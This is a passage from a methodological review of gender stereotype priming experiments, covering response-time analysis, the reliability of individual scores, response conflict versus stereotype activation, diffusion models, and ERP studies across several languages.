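| Take the median | 520 ms |
| Average the logarithms and convert back | 663 ms |

Banaji and Hardin excluded slow responses. Lemm and colleagues set them to an upper limit and raised anything under 300 ms to 300 ms. Habibi and Khurana used medians. Exclusion is reasonable if very slow responses have nothing to do with the pair of words, while replacement keeps a record that the response was slow. A median needs no limit, but it doesn't reflect how slow the slow responses were, which is a loss if inconsistent pairs sometimes cause long hesitations.

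A single limit on response times removes more responses from slow participants than from fast ones. Researchers can avoid this by setting the limit separately for each person, for example at 2.5 standard deviations from that person's own mean. They should choose the rule before looking at the results. It also helps to report a second analysis that includes the excluded responses. Banaji and Hardin found the same pattern when they put those responses back in.

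Researchers usually leave out wrong answers when they analyze response times, because a participant who pressed the wrong key may have misread the target. The errors are still worth checking. If people make more of them on inconsistent pairs, response times alone understate the priming effect.

Taking logarithms of response times shortens the tail and turns the priming effect into a proportional difference instead of a difference in milliseconds. If one participant takes 500 ms for consistent pairs and 520 ms for inconsistent ones, and another takes 1,000 and 1,020 ms, both have a priming effect of 20 ms. But the first slowed by 4% and the second by 2%, so the first effect is about twice as large in logarithms. Comparing proportions is often sensible, since slow responders tend to show larger differences of every kind. An alternative is to convert each person's times to *z*-scores by subtracting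 their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

In the older experiments, researchers averaged each participant's times over all the words before testing the effect. This method treats the participants, but not the words, as a sample from a larger population. The large F value in Banaji and Hardin's first experiment is therefore strong evidence that new participants would show the effect with the same primes, but weaker evidence that it would appear with new primes. If a few words such as *goddess* produced most of an effect, the test would not reveal it.

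Many researchers now use a mixed model instead, which analyses every response and treats both participants and words as samples. In one version, the time of participant *i* for prime *p* and target *t* is:

$$\log RT_{ipt} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C_{pt} + (u_i + v_i C_{pt}) + (a_p + b_p C_{pt}) + c_t + \varepsilon_{ipt}$$

Here *C* is ½ for an inconsistent pair and −½ for a consistent one, so $\beta_1$ is the average priming effect. The term $u_i$ allows for fast and slow participants, and $v_i$ allows each participant's priming effect to differ from the average. The terms $a_p$ and $b_p$ do the same for each prime, $c_t$ allows for easy and difficult targets, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining noise. If priming varies a lot from one prime to another, the model gives a wider margin of error for $\beta_1$. Allowing for variation between words is more useful for primes than for pronouns, because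 English has thousands of role nouns, while an experiment with six pronouns has already used nearly all the gendered ones.

### Why one person's score is noisy

The same data can give a precise average for a group and a poor estimate for each person in it. To see why, take the 108 consistent and 108 inconsistent trials that each participant completed in Banaji and Hardin's first experiment, and suppose that one person's response times typically vary by 150 ms from trial to trial. The standard error of that person's priming score is then:

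$$150 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{108} + \tfrac{1}{108}} \approx 20 \text{ ms}$$

Suppose also that people's true priming effects average 25 ms, with a standard deviation of 10 ms. The measured scores will have a standard deviation of about 23 ms, because the noise adds to the true differences between people ($\sqrt{20^2 + 10^2} \approx 22.4$, or 22.7 without rounding the 20). The average of 68 people's scores has a standard error of 23/√68, or just under 3 ms, so an average of 25 ms is about nine standard errors above zero. But one person's score has a margin of error of about 40 ms in either direction. Roughly one in nine people with a true effect of 25 ms would score below zero and appear to have the opposite association.

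Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people. In this example it is 10² / 22.7², or about .19. If people were more alike, reliability would be lower, even though the group average would be more precise. A strong group effect therefore doesn't guarantee that the test can rank individuals.

Real data on ordinary semantic priming give similar figures. Yap and Hutchison (*Individual Differences in Semantic Priming Performance*, 2015) analysed lexical decisions from 498 people who attended two sessions no more than a week apart. They calculated each person's priming effect separately for odd and even trials, and again for the first and second sessions, to check whether the same people scored high both times.

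| Type of related pair | Odd and even trials | First and second sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Target is the most common response to the prime | .21 to .27 | .25 to .31 |
| Target is a less common response | .07 to .08 | .07 to .11 |

Each of these correlations is between scores from two halves of the data, each with about 50 related and 50 unrelated trials. A longer test is more reliable, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long should have reliability $kr / (1 + (k-1)r)$. Combining the two halves raises the estimated reliability from .25 to .40. To reach .80, a common minimum for comparing individuals, the test would have to be 12 times as long as each half, with about 600 related and 600 unrelated trials, and participants would have to stay equally attentive throughout.

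The lower row is probably more relevant to gender stereotypes. Few people would give *she* as their first response to *nurse*, so most stereotypical pairs are likely to resemble the weaker associates. However, Lemm and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Kawakami and Dovidio in which priming from stereotypical traits to photographs of students was reasonably reliable over time. Reliability depends on the task, the words and the participants, so researchers need to measure it in each new test.

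Yap and Hutchison discuss earlier experiments in which reliability was zero when the SOA was short and few of the pairs were related, the conditions that best prevent strategies. Reliability rose when participants had more reason to use the prime. One explanation is that people differ consistently in how they deliberately use a prime, while automatic activation varies almost at random from one occasion to the next. If so, making a test more automatic makes individual scores less reliable.

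Even the stable part of a score may not reflect the association the researcher wants to measure. In Yap and Hutchison's data, people showed slightly more priming if they did better on an attention task that required looking away from a flash on the screen. Better readers also tended to show more priming. These correlations were only around .1, but they came from words with no particular connection to gender. In a gender test, a participant with good concentration might therefore score higher than someone with the same stereotypes but weaker concentration.

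### Comparing the score with what people say they believe

Banaji and Hardin found that priming scores had a correlation of .037 with explicit gender stereotypes, −.003 with views on reforming sexist language, and −.050 with views on how much gender matters in everyday life. All three correlations fit their view that automatic and explicit stereotyping are separate.

Noise makes that hard to establish. Random error in either measure reduces the correlation between them:

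$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of priming score} \times \text{reliability of questionnaire}}$$

Banaji and Hardin do not report the reliability of their priming scores. If it was .30 and the questionnaire's was .80, the square root of their product is .49, so a true correlation of .50 would appear as about .24. An experiment with 66 participants would detect a correlation of that size only about half the time. With the same reliabilities, the upper limit of about .27 for the observed correlation with explicit stereotypes would correspond to a true correlation of about .55.

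These scores could not identify people with stereotyped opinions, but the near-zero correlations do not show that the associations and the opinions are unrelated. Testing whether they are related would take many more trials per person, or a statistical model that separates noise from true differences, and preferably several hundred participants.

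## Telling stereotype activation apart from response conflict

The strongest priming effects come from tasks in which participants classify the target as male or female, and these tasks also allow response priming. The prime *nurse* suggests the answer "female", which is right for *she* and wrong for *he*, so people can be faster on consistent pairs even if *nurse* does not make *she* easier to recognise.

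### Two explanations of the same response times

Suppose that a participant first recognises the pronoun and then chooses and presses a key. The times below are invented.

| Explanation | Pair | Recognising the pronoun | Choosing and pressing a key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic priming | *nurse–she* | 320 ms | 180 ms | 500 ms |
| Semantic priming | *nurse–he* | 350 ms | 180 ms | 530 ms |
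| Response priming | *nurse–she* | 350 ms | 150 ms | 500 ms |
| Response priming | *nurse–he* | 350 ms | 180 ms | 530 ms |

Under semantic priming, activation spreads from *nurse* to *she*, so the participant recognises *she* 30 ms sooner than *he*, but takes equally long to press the key for either pronoun. Under response priming, the participant recognises both pronouns equally quickly, but *nurse* has led them to prepare to press F. They only have to finish that movement when *she* appears, but have to stop it and press M when *he* appears.

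Stereotype activation and response conflict may both operate in a single trial, and the experimenter records only the total response time, which is the same under both explanations. Pairing every prime with every target cancels out each word's general effect on response time, but it does not separate the two processes. Response conflict depends on the combination of prime and target, so it remains in the priming effect.

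Response priming with a word like *nurse* still involves a stereotype, because *nurse* can bias someone toward the F key only if they connect nurses with women. But it shows only that people who are sorting words by gender also sort the prime, even though they were told to ignore it. It does not show that *nurse* brings women to mind when nobody has mentioned gender, which is what most people would understand by automatic stereotyping.

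### Tasks in which the prime cannot suggest an answer

Researchers can avoid response conflict by using a task in which consistent and inconsistent pairs require the same key. In lexical decision, *she* and *he* both require the "word" key. If participants sort targets into personal names and towns, *Carol* and *Adam* both require the "name" key. Someone who reads *ballet* may still think "female", but there is no key for that answer. If *ballet* makes them lean towards the "name" key, it helps *Carol* and *Adam* equally, so it doesn't change the difference between them.

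The pronoun-or-not task in Banaji and Hardin's second experiment was of this kind, but it left the effect of stereotypical primes uncertain. Müller and Rothermund tested this effect again in *What does it take to activate stereotypes?* (2014), a preregistered replication of the 1996 experiments. As Huang and Rothermund describe the test in *Automatic Activation of Age Stereotypes*, participants saw a prime such as *ballet* or *computer*, then classified a target such as *Carol*, *Adam*, *Hamburg* or *Berlin* as a person's name or a town. They were no faster to recognise names that matched the gender stereotype of the prime.

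The replication appeared in a special issue of the journal *Social Psychology* whose editors accepted each study before its authors collected any data. Nosek and Lakens (2014), in *Registered Reports*, explain that they invited an author of the original work to review each plan and promised to publish the results whatever they were. Müller and Rothermund therefore had little room to choose a convenient analysis. Marsman, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2017), in *A Bayesian bird's eye view*, reanalysed the issue's replications and found at least some support for no effect in 51 of 60 tests.

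An earlier experiment with a similar task had the opposite result. In *Spontaneous Gender-Stereotypical Categorization of Trait Labels and Job Labels*, Karylowski, Motes and colleagues (2001) showed 31 students first names and scrambled letters as targets and asked of each, "Is this a name?" The primes were traits and jobs that are not gendered by definition. Students recognised male names in 647 ms after masculine primes and 661 ms after feminine ones. They recognised female names in 655 ms after feminine primes and 669 ms after masculine ones. The 14 ms priming effect was statistically reliable, F(1, 27) = 6.17, although the F value implies a confidence interval of roughly 2 to 26 ms.

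The effect was clear only for names typical of an older generation. Karylowski and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that students see older people as more stereotypically masculine or feminine. However, the difference between older and younger names was not statistically significant (p < .09), so the experiment is weak evidence that a name's generation influences the effect.

A bigger difficulty is the SOA of 2,200 ms, which is long enough for people to form an expectation. Karylowski and colleagues consider deliberate strategies unlikely, because the task had no obvious connection with gender and no student guessed its purpose. But the students had to remember each prime for a question at the end of the trial. Someone who keeps *nurse* in mind for two seconds may well picture a woman without intending to. Response priming could not explain that effect. It would be due to a stereotype,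 but it would not be the fast spread of activation that short-SOA experiments are designed to measure.

### The same words in two tasks

In *Stereotype-based priming without stereotype activation*, Tsamadi, Falbén and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of task directly. Participants saw a man's or a woman's face for 250 ms, followed by one of ten object words, such as *lipstick* or *hammer*. Thirty-three participants classified each object as stereotypically feminine or masculine. Another 34 saw the same words mixed with nonwords and decided whether each item was a word (a lexical decision task).

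| Task | Consistent pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Priming effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine or masculine? | 562 ms | 575 ms | 13 ms |
| Word or nonword? | 560.5 ms | 558.5 ms | −2 ms |

Participants in the classification task were also more accurate on consistent pairs (91.5%) than on inconsistent ones (89%), while those making lexical decisions showed no reliable difference. The contrast between the tasks was itself statistically reliable, which matters because a significant result in one task and a non-significant result in the other do not by themselves show that the tasks differ.

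The pattern extends beyond these ten words. *Taking Priming to Task* (White, Danek and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments on gender and racial stereotypes, in which effects were more consistent when the task allowed response priming as well as semantic priming. *Sequential Stereotype Priming* (Kidder, White and colleagues, 2018) combines 87 effects from 39 studies with 5,497 participants and reports that the size of the effect depended on whether the prime was related to the response. *Comparing person and people perception* (Persson, Golubickis and colleagues, 2021) gives the averages for three tasks.

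| Task | Can the prime suggest an answer? | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the target by stereotype | Yes | 0.52 |
| Lexical decision | No | 0.16 |
| Read the target aloud | No | 0.02 |

Only the effect for classification was reliably different from zero. These averages combine experiments that differ in other ways. Kidder and colleagues found that the effect also varied with SOA, target type, prime repetition and the kind of stereotype, so the figures for gender alone may be somewhat different.

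Most experiments are too small to detect an effect of 0.16. If *d* is the mean priming effect divided by its standard deviation across participants, an experiment needs about 310 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 34 people, the chance is about 15%. Tsamadi and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.52, so their lexical decision result is weak evidence on whether a small effect exists. The comparison between tasks is stronger evidence, and it suggests that response priming accounts for most of the effect in classification tasks.

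### Separating a head start from faster uptake

Comparing tasks is an indirect method, because a new task changes more than the meaning of the keys. A drift diffusion model allows researchers to look for both processes within a single classification task. It treats a decision as a gradual collection of noisy evidence, which ends when the evidence reaches one of two thresholds, here "feminine" at the top and "masculine" at the bottom. The model has four main parameters:

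- The drift rate *v* is the speed at which evidence builds up from the target.
- The boundary separation *a* is the distance between the thresholds.
- The starting point *z* is the position of the evidence before the target appears, from 0 at the bottom threshold to 1 at the top.
- The non-decision time $t_0$ covers everything else, such as seeing the word and moving a finger.

Ignoring the noise, the time to classify a feminine target is the non-decision time plus the distance from the starting point to the top threshold, divided by the drift rate:

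$$RT_{\text{feminine}} \approx t_0 + \frac{(1 - z)\,a}{v}$$

For a masculine target, the distance is *za* instead. If seeing a woman's face prepares people to answer "feminine", *z* should be above one half after female faces and below it after male ones. If the face makes feminine words easier to process, *v* should be higher for consistent pairs. The two changes can have the same effect on the average response time, but they affect errors and the spread of response times differently, so researchers can estimate *z* and *v* separately.

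Tsamadi and colleagues fitted such a model to their classification data. The estimated starting point was .531 after female faces and .453 after male faces, and the boundary separation was 1.057. Putting these estimates into the formula gives the following decision times, which exclude $t_0$.

| Face | Target | Distance to threshold | Drift rate | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | Feminine (consistent) | .496 | 3.25 | 152 ms |
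| Male | Feminine (inconsistent) | .578 | 3.59 | 161 ms |
| Male | Masculine (consistent) | .479 | 3.39 | 141 ms |
| Female | Masculine (inconsistent) | .561 | 3.56 | 158 ms |

The resulting priming effect is 12 to 13 ms, close to the observed 13 ms. Consistent pairs have shorter distances but also lower drift rates. With equal drift rates, the starting points would have produced an effect of about 24 ms, so the higher drift rates of inconsistent pairs cancelled roughly half of it.

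That last finding is uncertain. Tsamadi and colleagues estimate a probability of about 12% for feminine targets and 24% for masculine ones that the true difference in drift rate runs the other way. The evidence that the face affects the starting point is much stronger. Letting the starting point depend on the face improved the model's fit by 268 points on their scale, where they count a difference of 5 as strong evidence, while letting the drift rate depend on the face instead improved it by only 66.

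Tsamadi and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the priming effect did not come from stereotype activation at all. The starting point captures whatever happened before the target appeared. The participant could have been preparing a key press, but might also have had the idea of femininity in mind. That would be a kind of activation, though of a category and not of the word *lipstick*. The result also may not carry over to primes like *nurse*, because the primes in this study were faces. A woman's face suggests the answer "feminine" without any stereotype, and the stereotype comes in only because participants had to classify *lipstick* as feminine.

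Persson and colleagues extended the method by using occupations such as *nurse* and *engineer* as targets. They showed 76 participants between one and four faces of the same sex before each word. In ordinary semantic priming, several related primes tend to have a larger effect than one, but in this study four faces had no more effect than one. The effect again appeared in the model's starting point. Response priming easily explains these results, because four women's faces suggest the same answer as one.

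Studies using diffusion models do not always find the priming effect in the same parameter. In *Associative and Identity Words Promote the Speed of Visual Categorization*, 47 participants classified faces as male or female after words such as *man* and *beard*. Matching words shortened the non-decision time, which includes both seeing the face and pressing the key, so the result is compatible with either stereotype activation or response conflict.

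### Could lexical decision be too insensitive?

Tsamadi and colleagues acknowledge that lexical decision may miss subtle effects. Their task may have been especially insensitive because it showed each of the ten words 60 times. After a few dozen repetitions, people probably recognise *lipstick* so quickly that a prime can't speed up their response much. Habibi and Khurana, who did find priming from strangers' faces in lexical decision, used 24 words and showed each about twice. But their experiment was also small, so the difference in repetition is only a possible explanation of the conflicting results.

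Lexical decision can detect ordinary associations between pictures and words. Huang and Rothermund cite an experiment by Casper and colleagues (2011) in which a picture of sugar sped up responses to *sweet*, but stereotypical pairs showed no priming. The links between social groups and their stereotypical traits were therefore either absent or much weaker than the link between sugar and sweetness.

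Some studies have reported stereotype priming in lexical decision without the right comparison. Huang and Rothermund point to two, by Kawakami and colleagues (2002) and Verhaeghen and colleagues (2011). Both measured the effect as the difference between stereotypical and other words after the same prime, for example *old–experienced* against *old–active*. Without a comparison with the same word after a different prime, such as *young–experienced*, this difference may only mean that *experienced* is an easier word than *active*.

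### Attention to the prime

Participants told to ignore a face may not notice the feature being studied, whether that is its sex, age or expression. Between 2007 and 2011, Spruyt and colleagues found that semantic priming appeared only when participants attended to the dimension that connected prime and target. This complicates the comparison between tasks, because response keys for "masculine" and "feminine" both make response priming possible and draw attention to gender. Lexical decision removes the response priming and the cue to attend to gender, so the missing effect might be due to a lack of attention to gender.

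Huang and Rothermund tested this explanation with age stereotypes, not gender stereotypes, in three preregistered experiments with a total of 211 participants. Young German speakers saw a young or an old face, then made a lexical decision about a string of letters. The words were traits that people associate with the young or the old, such as *lonely*. After some trials (every trial in the second experiment), participants said whether a label such as "old" matched the face they had seen. They were right about 90% of the time, so they had clearly noticed its age.

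None of the experiments showed reliable priming. In the first, with an SOA of 500 ms, participants were if anything about 9 ms slower on matching pairs. The third used an SOA of 250 ms, in case activation fades quickly or participants had time to suppress it, but there was still no reliable priming.

The second experiment addressed a subtler possibility. Opposites such as *black* and *white* can prime each other, so an old face might activate *healthy* as well as *frail*. Both kinds of pair would then be faster than normal, and the difference between them would disappear. Huang and Rothermund therefore added a neutral prime, a picture of random visual noise. Participants responded no faster after faces than after noise, which gives no support to this explanation. (The same possibility exists for gender, where a man's face might activate *gentle* as the opposite of a masculine trait.)

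Huang and Rothermund also combined the three experiments. The estimated priming effect was about −0.5 ms, with a margin of error from roughly −6 to 5 ms. They say the combined analysis could rule out even a negligible effect. Judging by its standard error, however, the analysis had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 8 ms, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. A typical effect of 15 or 20 ms is very unlikely, but one of 3 or 4 ms remains possible.

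These results weaken inattention as a general explanation, but they leave the question open for gender. People may classify faces by sex more readily than by age, and the kind of stereotype was one factor that mattered in Kidder and colleagues' analysis. The natural next step would be to repeat the experiment with male and female faces, asking participants to remember the sex of each face while they make lexical decisions about words such as *gentle* and *forceful*.

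Karylowski and colleagues' experiment hints that priming may not require attention to the prime's meaning. After each name, about half of the students answered a question about the meaning of the prime, while the others said only whether it contained a particular letter. The priming effect did not depend on which question they answered. However, with about 15 students in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

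### Stereotypes that depend on the situation

Another reply is that single words and faces are the wrong primes. In work by Casper and colleagues (2010, 2011), a social group activated a stereotypical trait only in a matching situation. Participants responded faster to *slow* when the prime was an old person who "is crossing the street", but not when the old person "is watering the flowers". On this account, people remember something closer to a statement, such as "old people walk slowly", than to a general link between *old* and *slow*, and they retrieve it when the situation makes it relevant.

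This would explain why so many experiments with isolated primes show no effect once they exclude response priming. It also fits everyday experience, since people rarely encounter a category without a setting. But the evidence is modest. Huang and Rothermund report effects of only 6 to 8 ms in their own earlier lexical decision experiments with combined primes.

They also cite Wigboldus and colleagues (2003) to support the claim that context plays a role. That study was about the traits people infer when they read about someone's behaviour, and later research has cast doubt on how far stereotypes shape such inferences. In *When the punk wishes you a great day, he still appears friendly*, Mangels and Degner (2023) found that stereotypes do not reliably guide these inferences.

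A gender version of the context experiment might show a woman comforting a child, followed by the target *gentle*. It would also need a man comforting a child, because the action suggests gentleness no matter who performs it. The priming effect would be the difference between responses to the target after the woman and after the man in the same scene. Adding a second scene unrelated to gentleness would test whether the effect depends on context.

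If the effect of gender in context is also around 7 ms, an experiment would need about 80 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is fairly large but practical. This assumes 108 consistent and 108 inconsistent trials per person and the same variability as in the earlier example (a 20 ms standard error for each person's score and a true spread of 10 ms between people). The list should also include some ordinary associates, such as *bread–butter*. If those pairs show priming and the gender pairs do not, the researcher can be fairly confident that the task could detect an association of ordinary strength.

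## Pronouns, grammatical gender and brain responses

English nouns seldom show gender in their form, so *nurse* can favour *she* only through its meaning. In languages such as Spanish, Italian and Greek, every noun has a grammatical gender, and the ending usually shows which. The Spanish word *enfermera* (female nurse) ends in *-a*, like most feminine nouns, and people also associate nursing with women. If participants classify a feminine pronoun faster after *enfermera* than after a masculine noun, either the ending or the stereotype could be responsible.

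A noun's grammatical ending can be enough to produce gender priming. Casado, Sá-Leite and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the nature of the gender-congruency effect*, showed 45 Spanish speakers a plural noun for 50 ms, followed immediately by *estas* or *estos*, the feminine and masculine forms of "these". Participants pressed a key to say which form it was. Forty of the nouns were animal names such as *jirafas* (giraffes), which is grammatically feminine whatever the animals' sex. The table shows the priming effects, calculated from the reported means.

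| Prime | Example | Feminine target | Masculine target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal name | *jirafas* (giraffes) | 25 ms | 43 ms |
| Person, no stereotype | *señoras* (ladies) | 44 ms | 43 ms |
| Person, matching stereotype | *enfermeras* (nurses) | 43 ms | 48 ms |

The stereotype seems to have added almost nothing to the effect, which averaged 45 ms for nouns with a matching stereotype and 44 ms for nouns that refer to people but carry no stereotype. A researcher who tested only words like *enfermeras* could easily have attributed to the stereotype an effect that the word's ending produces by itself.

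The result for animals may not extend to personal pronouns. Padovani, Cacciari and Preti found in *L'attivazione degli stereotipi di genere in Italiano* that Italian words such as *babbo* (dad) primed *lui* (he), but that grammatical gender alone had no reliable effect. The difference may arise because *estas jirafas* (these giraffes) is an ordinary Spanish phrase, so speakers have a lot of practice matching those two endings.

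### Stereotypes without the ending

Italian also has nouns with a single form for women and men, such as *insegnante* (teacher) and *conducente* (driver). Cacciari and Padovani (2007), in *Further evidence on gender stereotype priming in language*, used such role nouns as primes for *lei* (she) and *lui* (he), with stereotype-free nouns as a control. They found no effect of stereotypes in their first experiment, but found one in the second, where they lengthened both the prime and the gap before the pronoun. According to Serafini and Pesciarelli, participants in the second experiment also had to remember the primes, so either the extra time or the extra attention could have caused the effect. Padovani and colleagues likewise found an effect of stereotypes only after adding 100 ms to both the prime and the gap.

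In *The Electrophysiological Underpinnings of Processing Gender Stereotypes in Language*, Siyanova-Chanturia, Pesciarelli and Cacciari (2012) used both kinds of noun in one experiment, with 30 primes in each cell of the design.

| | Favours *lei* | Favours *lui* |
|---|---|---|
| Marked ending, no stereotype | *passeggera* (female passenger) | *pensionato* (male pensioner) |
| Stereotype, unmarked ending | *insegnante* (teacher) | *conducente* (driver) |

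Students rated the words on a scale from 1 (only men) to 7 (only women). The average ratings were 4.0 for the marked words, 5.3 for the female-typed words and 2.4 for the male-typed words. The four word groups were similar in frequency, length and pleasantness. The procedure followed Banaji and Hardin's, with keys for masculine and feminine, but used an SOA of 500 ms. The analysis included 25 participants.

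| Prime | Pronoun | Consistent | Inconsistent | Priming effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked ending | *lui* | 549 ms | 568 ms | 19 ms |
| Marked ending | *lei* | 544 ms | 563 ms | 19 ms |
| Stereotype | *lui* | 547 ms | 562 ms | 15 ms |
| Stereotype | *lei* | 556 ms | 565 ms | 9 ms |

All four effects were statistically reliable. Stereotypes can therefore affect responses to pronouns when the noun's ending doesn't indicate gender, although response conflict is also a possible cause because of the response keys used.

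### What brain potentials add

Siyanova-Chanturia and colleagues also recorded event-related potentials (ERPs). An ERP is the average change in voltage on the scalp after a particular kind of event, such as *lui* appearing after *insegnante*. The response to a single word is too small to pick out from the brain's other electrical activity, but averaging about 30 trials largely cancels out that other activity.

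The experiment measured two parts of the ERP: the N400, which is larger when a word does not fit what came before, and the P300, a positive swing that grows when an unexpected event matters for the task. Despite their names, the N400 peaked about 300 ms after the pronoun and the P300 about 420 ms after it, perhaps because pronouns are short, common words that people process early.

An ERP has a value every few milliseconds, many of them before the key press, whereas a response time is a single total. Suppose that *lui* is hard to connect with *insegnante*, but participants press M before making the connection because they can answer from the form of the pronoun. The N400 would be larger and the response time would stay the same. The ERP could also reveal two changes that cancel out in the response time, such as slower recognition and a quicker decision. But researchers can examine many electrodes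 and time windows, which makes them more likely to find a difference by chance.

After primes whose endings marked gender, both pronouns produced a larger N400 when the genders clashed, and then a larger P300. After stereotypical primes, the N400 was larger for *lui* (he) following *insegnante* (teacher), F(1, 23) = 14.9, but did not differ reliably for *lei* (she) following *conducente* (driver), F(1, 23) = 0.66. Neither pronoun showed a P300 effect after these primes. Siyanova-Chanturia and colleagues infer that clashes with an ending involve knowledge of language and clashes with a stereotype involve knowledge of the world. They also conclude that participants accepted female drivers more readily than male teachers.

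Both conclusions are tentative. The P300 effect of marked primes appeared only in the female participants, who were about half of a small sample. Stereotypical primes sped up responses to *lei* by 9 ms, so *conducente* may still have affected how participants processed *lei*, even without an N400 difference.

### Faces in place of pronouns

In 2025, Serafini and Pesciarelli gave the same primes to 34 new participants, with either a pronoun or a photograph of a face as the target. Marked primes sped up responses to *lui* by 10 ms and to *lei* by 14 ms. For stereotypical primes, the differences were 3 and 5 ms, neither reliable, and the pronouns showed no N400 or P300 effect.

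Participants in this experiment responded to pronouns in about 470 ms, compared with about 550 ms in 2012. Each trial began automatically, whereas the 2012 participants pressed a button to start it. Serafini and Pesciarelli suggest that people fell into a routine of reacting to the target, which weakened the prime's influence. They note that responses were just as fast in Cacciari and Padovani's first experiment, which also found no effect. If reading *insegnante* automatically brings women to mind, it is surprising that such a small change in procedure could remove the effect. However, Serafini and Pesciarelli cite a 2019 experiment with masked primes, which participants did not notice, as evidence that the effect can be automatic.

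Faces gave clearer results. Stereotypical primes reliably sped up responses to the woman's face, while the 7 ms difference for the man's face just missed significance. The man's face produced a larger N400 after female-typed words such as *babysitter*, while the woman's face produced a larger P300 after male-typed words such as *falegname* (carpenter). Serafini and Pesciarelli interpret this to mean that people find it hard to fit a man in a female-typed role with the meaning of the word, but find a woman in a male-typed role merely less expected.

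Serafini and Pesciarelli (2026), in *Neural gender stereotype asymmetry in bidirectional word-face priming*, repeated the face condition with 33 new participants, who had to start each trial and read the primes. The priming effect was 21 ms for the man's face (489 versus 510 ms) and 9 ms for the woman's (499 versus 509 ms). The N400 and P300 results were similar to the 2025 results, but the positive response to the woman's face came later and further forward on the scalp.

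They also reversed the order, showing a face and then a string of letters for lexical decision. Participants responded faster to female-typed words after the woman's face, as expected, but they also responded faster to male-typed words. Serafini and Pesciarelli suggest that participants may have guessed the purpose of the study, or grown comfortable with women in traditionally male roles. A simpler explanation is that people responded faster to any word after that photograph. The experiment used only one woman's face and one man's, so any difference between the two pictures could be the cause. The article's table shows the opposite result, with faster responses to both kinds of word after the man's face, but the same explanation would apply. There was no reliable priming effect across the two kinds of word, which fits the weak results of other lexical decision experiments.

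### Greek and Norwegian role nouns

Some Greek role nouns have a masculine ending but can refer to a woman or a man. Chalyvidou and Weber (2025), in *The Role of Grammatical Gender and Gender Stereotypes in Noun Processing*, chose 36 of these, half male-typed, such as *idravlikós* (plumber), and half female-typed, such as *esthitikós* (beautician). In an online experiment with an SOA of 900 ms, 59 Greek speakers classified the pronouns *aftós* (he) and *aftí* (she). They classified *he* in 575 ms after male-typed nouns and 609 ms after female-typed ones, and *she* in 589 and 588 ms, respectively.

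Chalyvidou and Weber think the masculine ending made even *esthitikós* suggest a man, which weakened its female stereotype. But every role noun had a masculine ending, so a general push towards men would cancel out when the same pronoun is compared after the two kinds of noun. It should also have made *he* faster than *she* overall, but the averages were 592 ms for *he* and 589 ms for *she*. The ending might still interact with the stereotype. To test that, researchers would need nouns with equally strong stereotypes but different endings.

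Few Norwegian role nouns have an ending that shows the person's gender. In *“The Authors” Make Me Think Equally of Women and Men*, Kim, Öttl and colleagues (2023) used plurals such as "the ballet dancers" and "the miners" as primes. Participants sorted the target photographs by whether they showed two women, two men or one of each. The SOA was 1,250 ms, long enough for people to form expectations.

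In the first experiment, with 32 participants, the priming effect was 34 ms for pairs of women and 35 ms for pairs of men. The second had 38 participants and added nonsense strings and role nouns without a stereotype, such as "the oceanographers". The effect was 79 ms for pairs of men (857 against 936 ms) but 1 ms for pairs of women (890 against 891 ms). Female names still sped up responses to pairs of women by 78 ms compared with male names, so these pairs were not simply hard to prime. Kim and colleagues suggest that efforts to promote equality have taught people that women can do any job, but have done less to teach them the same about men.

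### Why the two mismatches may differ

Here are the priming effects of stereotypical primes, separated by target.

| Experiment | Male target | Female target | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian pronouns, 2012 | 15 ms | 9 ms | 12 ms |
| Italian pronouns, 2025 | 3 ms | 5 ms | 4 ms |
| Italian faces, 2026 | 21 ms | 9 ms | 15 ms |
| Greek pronouns | 34 ms | 1 ms | 17 ms |
| Norwegian faces, first experiment | 35 ms | 34 ms | 34 ms |
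| Norwegian faces, second experiment | 79 ms | 1 ms | 40 ms |

The effect is often larger for male targets, so a man in a female-typed role tends to cause more difficulty than a woman in a male-typed one. This difference does not show in an average. The two Norwegian experiments have similar averages, but nearly all of the effect in the second came from pairs of men.

One explanation is that people have stricter expectations of men. Women have moved into traditionally male jobs more than men have moved into traditionally female ones, so female drivers are more familiar than male nursery teachers. Tasks that do not depend on response times provide some support. *Gender stereotypes across the ages* (Siyanova-Chanturia, Warren et al., 2015) describes a study in which children aged 8 and 9 made up sentences pairing names with occupations. The children were less likely to pair a boy's name with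 a traditionally female job than a girl's name with a traditionally male one.

Another explanation is that people treat men as the default. Italian uses masculine forms for mixed groups, and most people asked to imagine a typical voter think of a man. *Conducente* may then suggest a man but still allow for a woman, whereas *insegnante* suggests only a woman. Both explanations predict more trouble with male teachers than with female drivers, so these experiments cannot easily separate them. The Spanish animal names weakly support the male default, because the effect was smaller for the feminine target even though people have no strict expectations about whether a giraffe should be male or female. But the difference between animal names and the other nouns was not statistically reliable (p = .08).

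Word form can have the opposite effect. The 2015 article also describes a German ERP experiment in which all the occupation nouns were grammatically masculine. Mismatches with "these women" produced a stronger late positive response than mismatches with "these men", possibly because "these men" still agreed with the nouns' grammatical gender.

There is also a less interesting explanation, which most of these experiments cannot exclude. With two kinds of prime and two targets, the asymmetry is arithmetically the same thing as a general difference between the primes:

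$$\text{effect}_{he} - \text{effect}_{she} = 2 \times (\overline{RT}_{\text{after female-typed}} - \overline{RT}_{\text{after male-typed}})$$

In the Greek experiment, people averaged 598.5 ms after female-typed nouns and 582 ms after male-typed ones. Twice that difference is 33 ms, which equals the gap between the effects for *he* (34 ms) and *she* (1 ms). A stricter female stereotype would produce this pattern, but so would anything else that slowed people after the female-typed nouns. Those nouns were slightly longer, for instance, averaging 11.5 letters against 10.6. The overall difference between the lists also just missed statistical significance (p = .055), so the evidence for an asymmetry in Greek is weaker than it appears from the separate tests of *he* and *she*.

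The same problem affects the brain responses to faces. These are the average voltages at the central electrodes in Serafini and Pesciarelli's 2025 experiment, in microvolts (µV).

| Time window | Face | After male-typed words | After female-typed words |
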